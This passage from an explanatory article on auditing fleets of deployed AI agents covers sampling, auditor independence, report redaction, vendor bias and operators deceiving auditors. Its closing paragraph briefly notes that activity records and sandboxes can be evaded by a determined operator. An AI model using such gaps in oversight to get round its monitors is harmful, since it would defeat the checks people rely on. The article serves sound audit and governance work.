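If one of the 59 fails, the upper limit rises to about 8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still support a rate below 5% needs a sample of 93. The auditor has to choose that number before seeing any results, or they might be tempted to keep adding deployments until the figure looks acceptable.

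A simple random sample can also miss the deployments that matter most. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 agents can change live customer data, and all 40 fail. They make up 2% of the fleet, so a sample of 59 has about a 30% chance of including none of them. The auditor should check all 40 and sample the rest. If many of the others come from one template, checking the template first will find any fault they share.

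The company also needs a complete list of its agents. Many companies have agents that nobody approved, and an agent missing from the list can't be selected. Letting managers nominate agents for the audit is worse than sampling from an incomplete list, since they will probably choose the tidy ones. The sample describes the fleet only at the time it was drawn, so the company has to draw a new one later.

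### Who pays the auditor

SB 315 prohibits a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may be lenient to get next year's contract. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year. Rotation has drawbacks, because each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified.

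Control over the report matters too. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive details but not findings that merely look bad. The terms of the OpenAI investigation were looser and let OpenAI remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work.

Vendors have an incentive to blame settings, because a bad setting is often the customer's mistake or quick to correct, while a fault in a model may worry every customer. An explanation that blames the settings, like Amazon's for its outage, may be accurate and still omit what the model did. An auditor who reports to the operator should therefore ask for the agent's full record before accepting a vendor's diagnosis.

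Companies that sell scanners have the opposite bias, since a long list of faults makes their product look useful. An operator can reduce this bias by paying a fixed fee, hiring an auditor who doesn't also sell the fixes, and asking for a demonstration of every severe finding.

Operators may avoid audits because they see a written list of their own faults as a legal risk. A federal court ordered Capital One, for example, to hand over a security consultant's report on its breach. Voluntary audits will therefore tend to miss some of the companies that need them most.

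An operator can also deceive an auditor. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI systems in use, including activity records and sandboxes, and found none adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade them. Most of the methods assume that the operator reports honestly. A small software company is much easier to audit, but its auditor should still get the list of permissions directly from the cloud provider instead of accepting a spreadsheet from the company.
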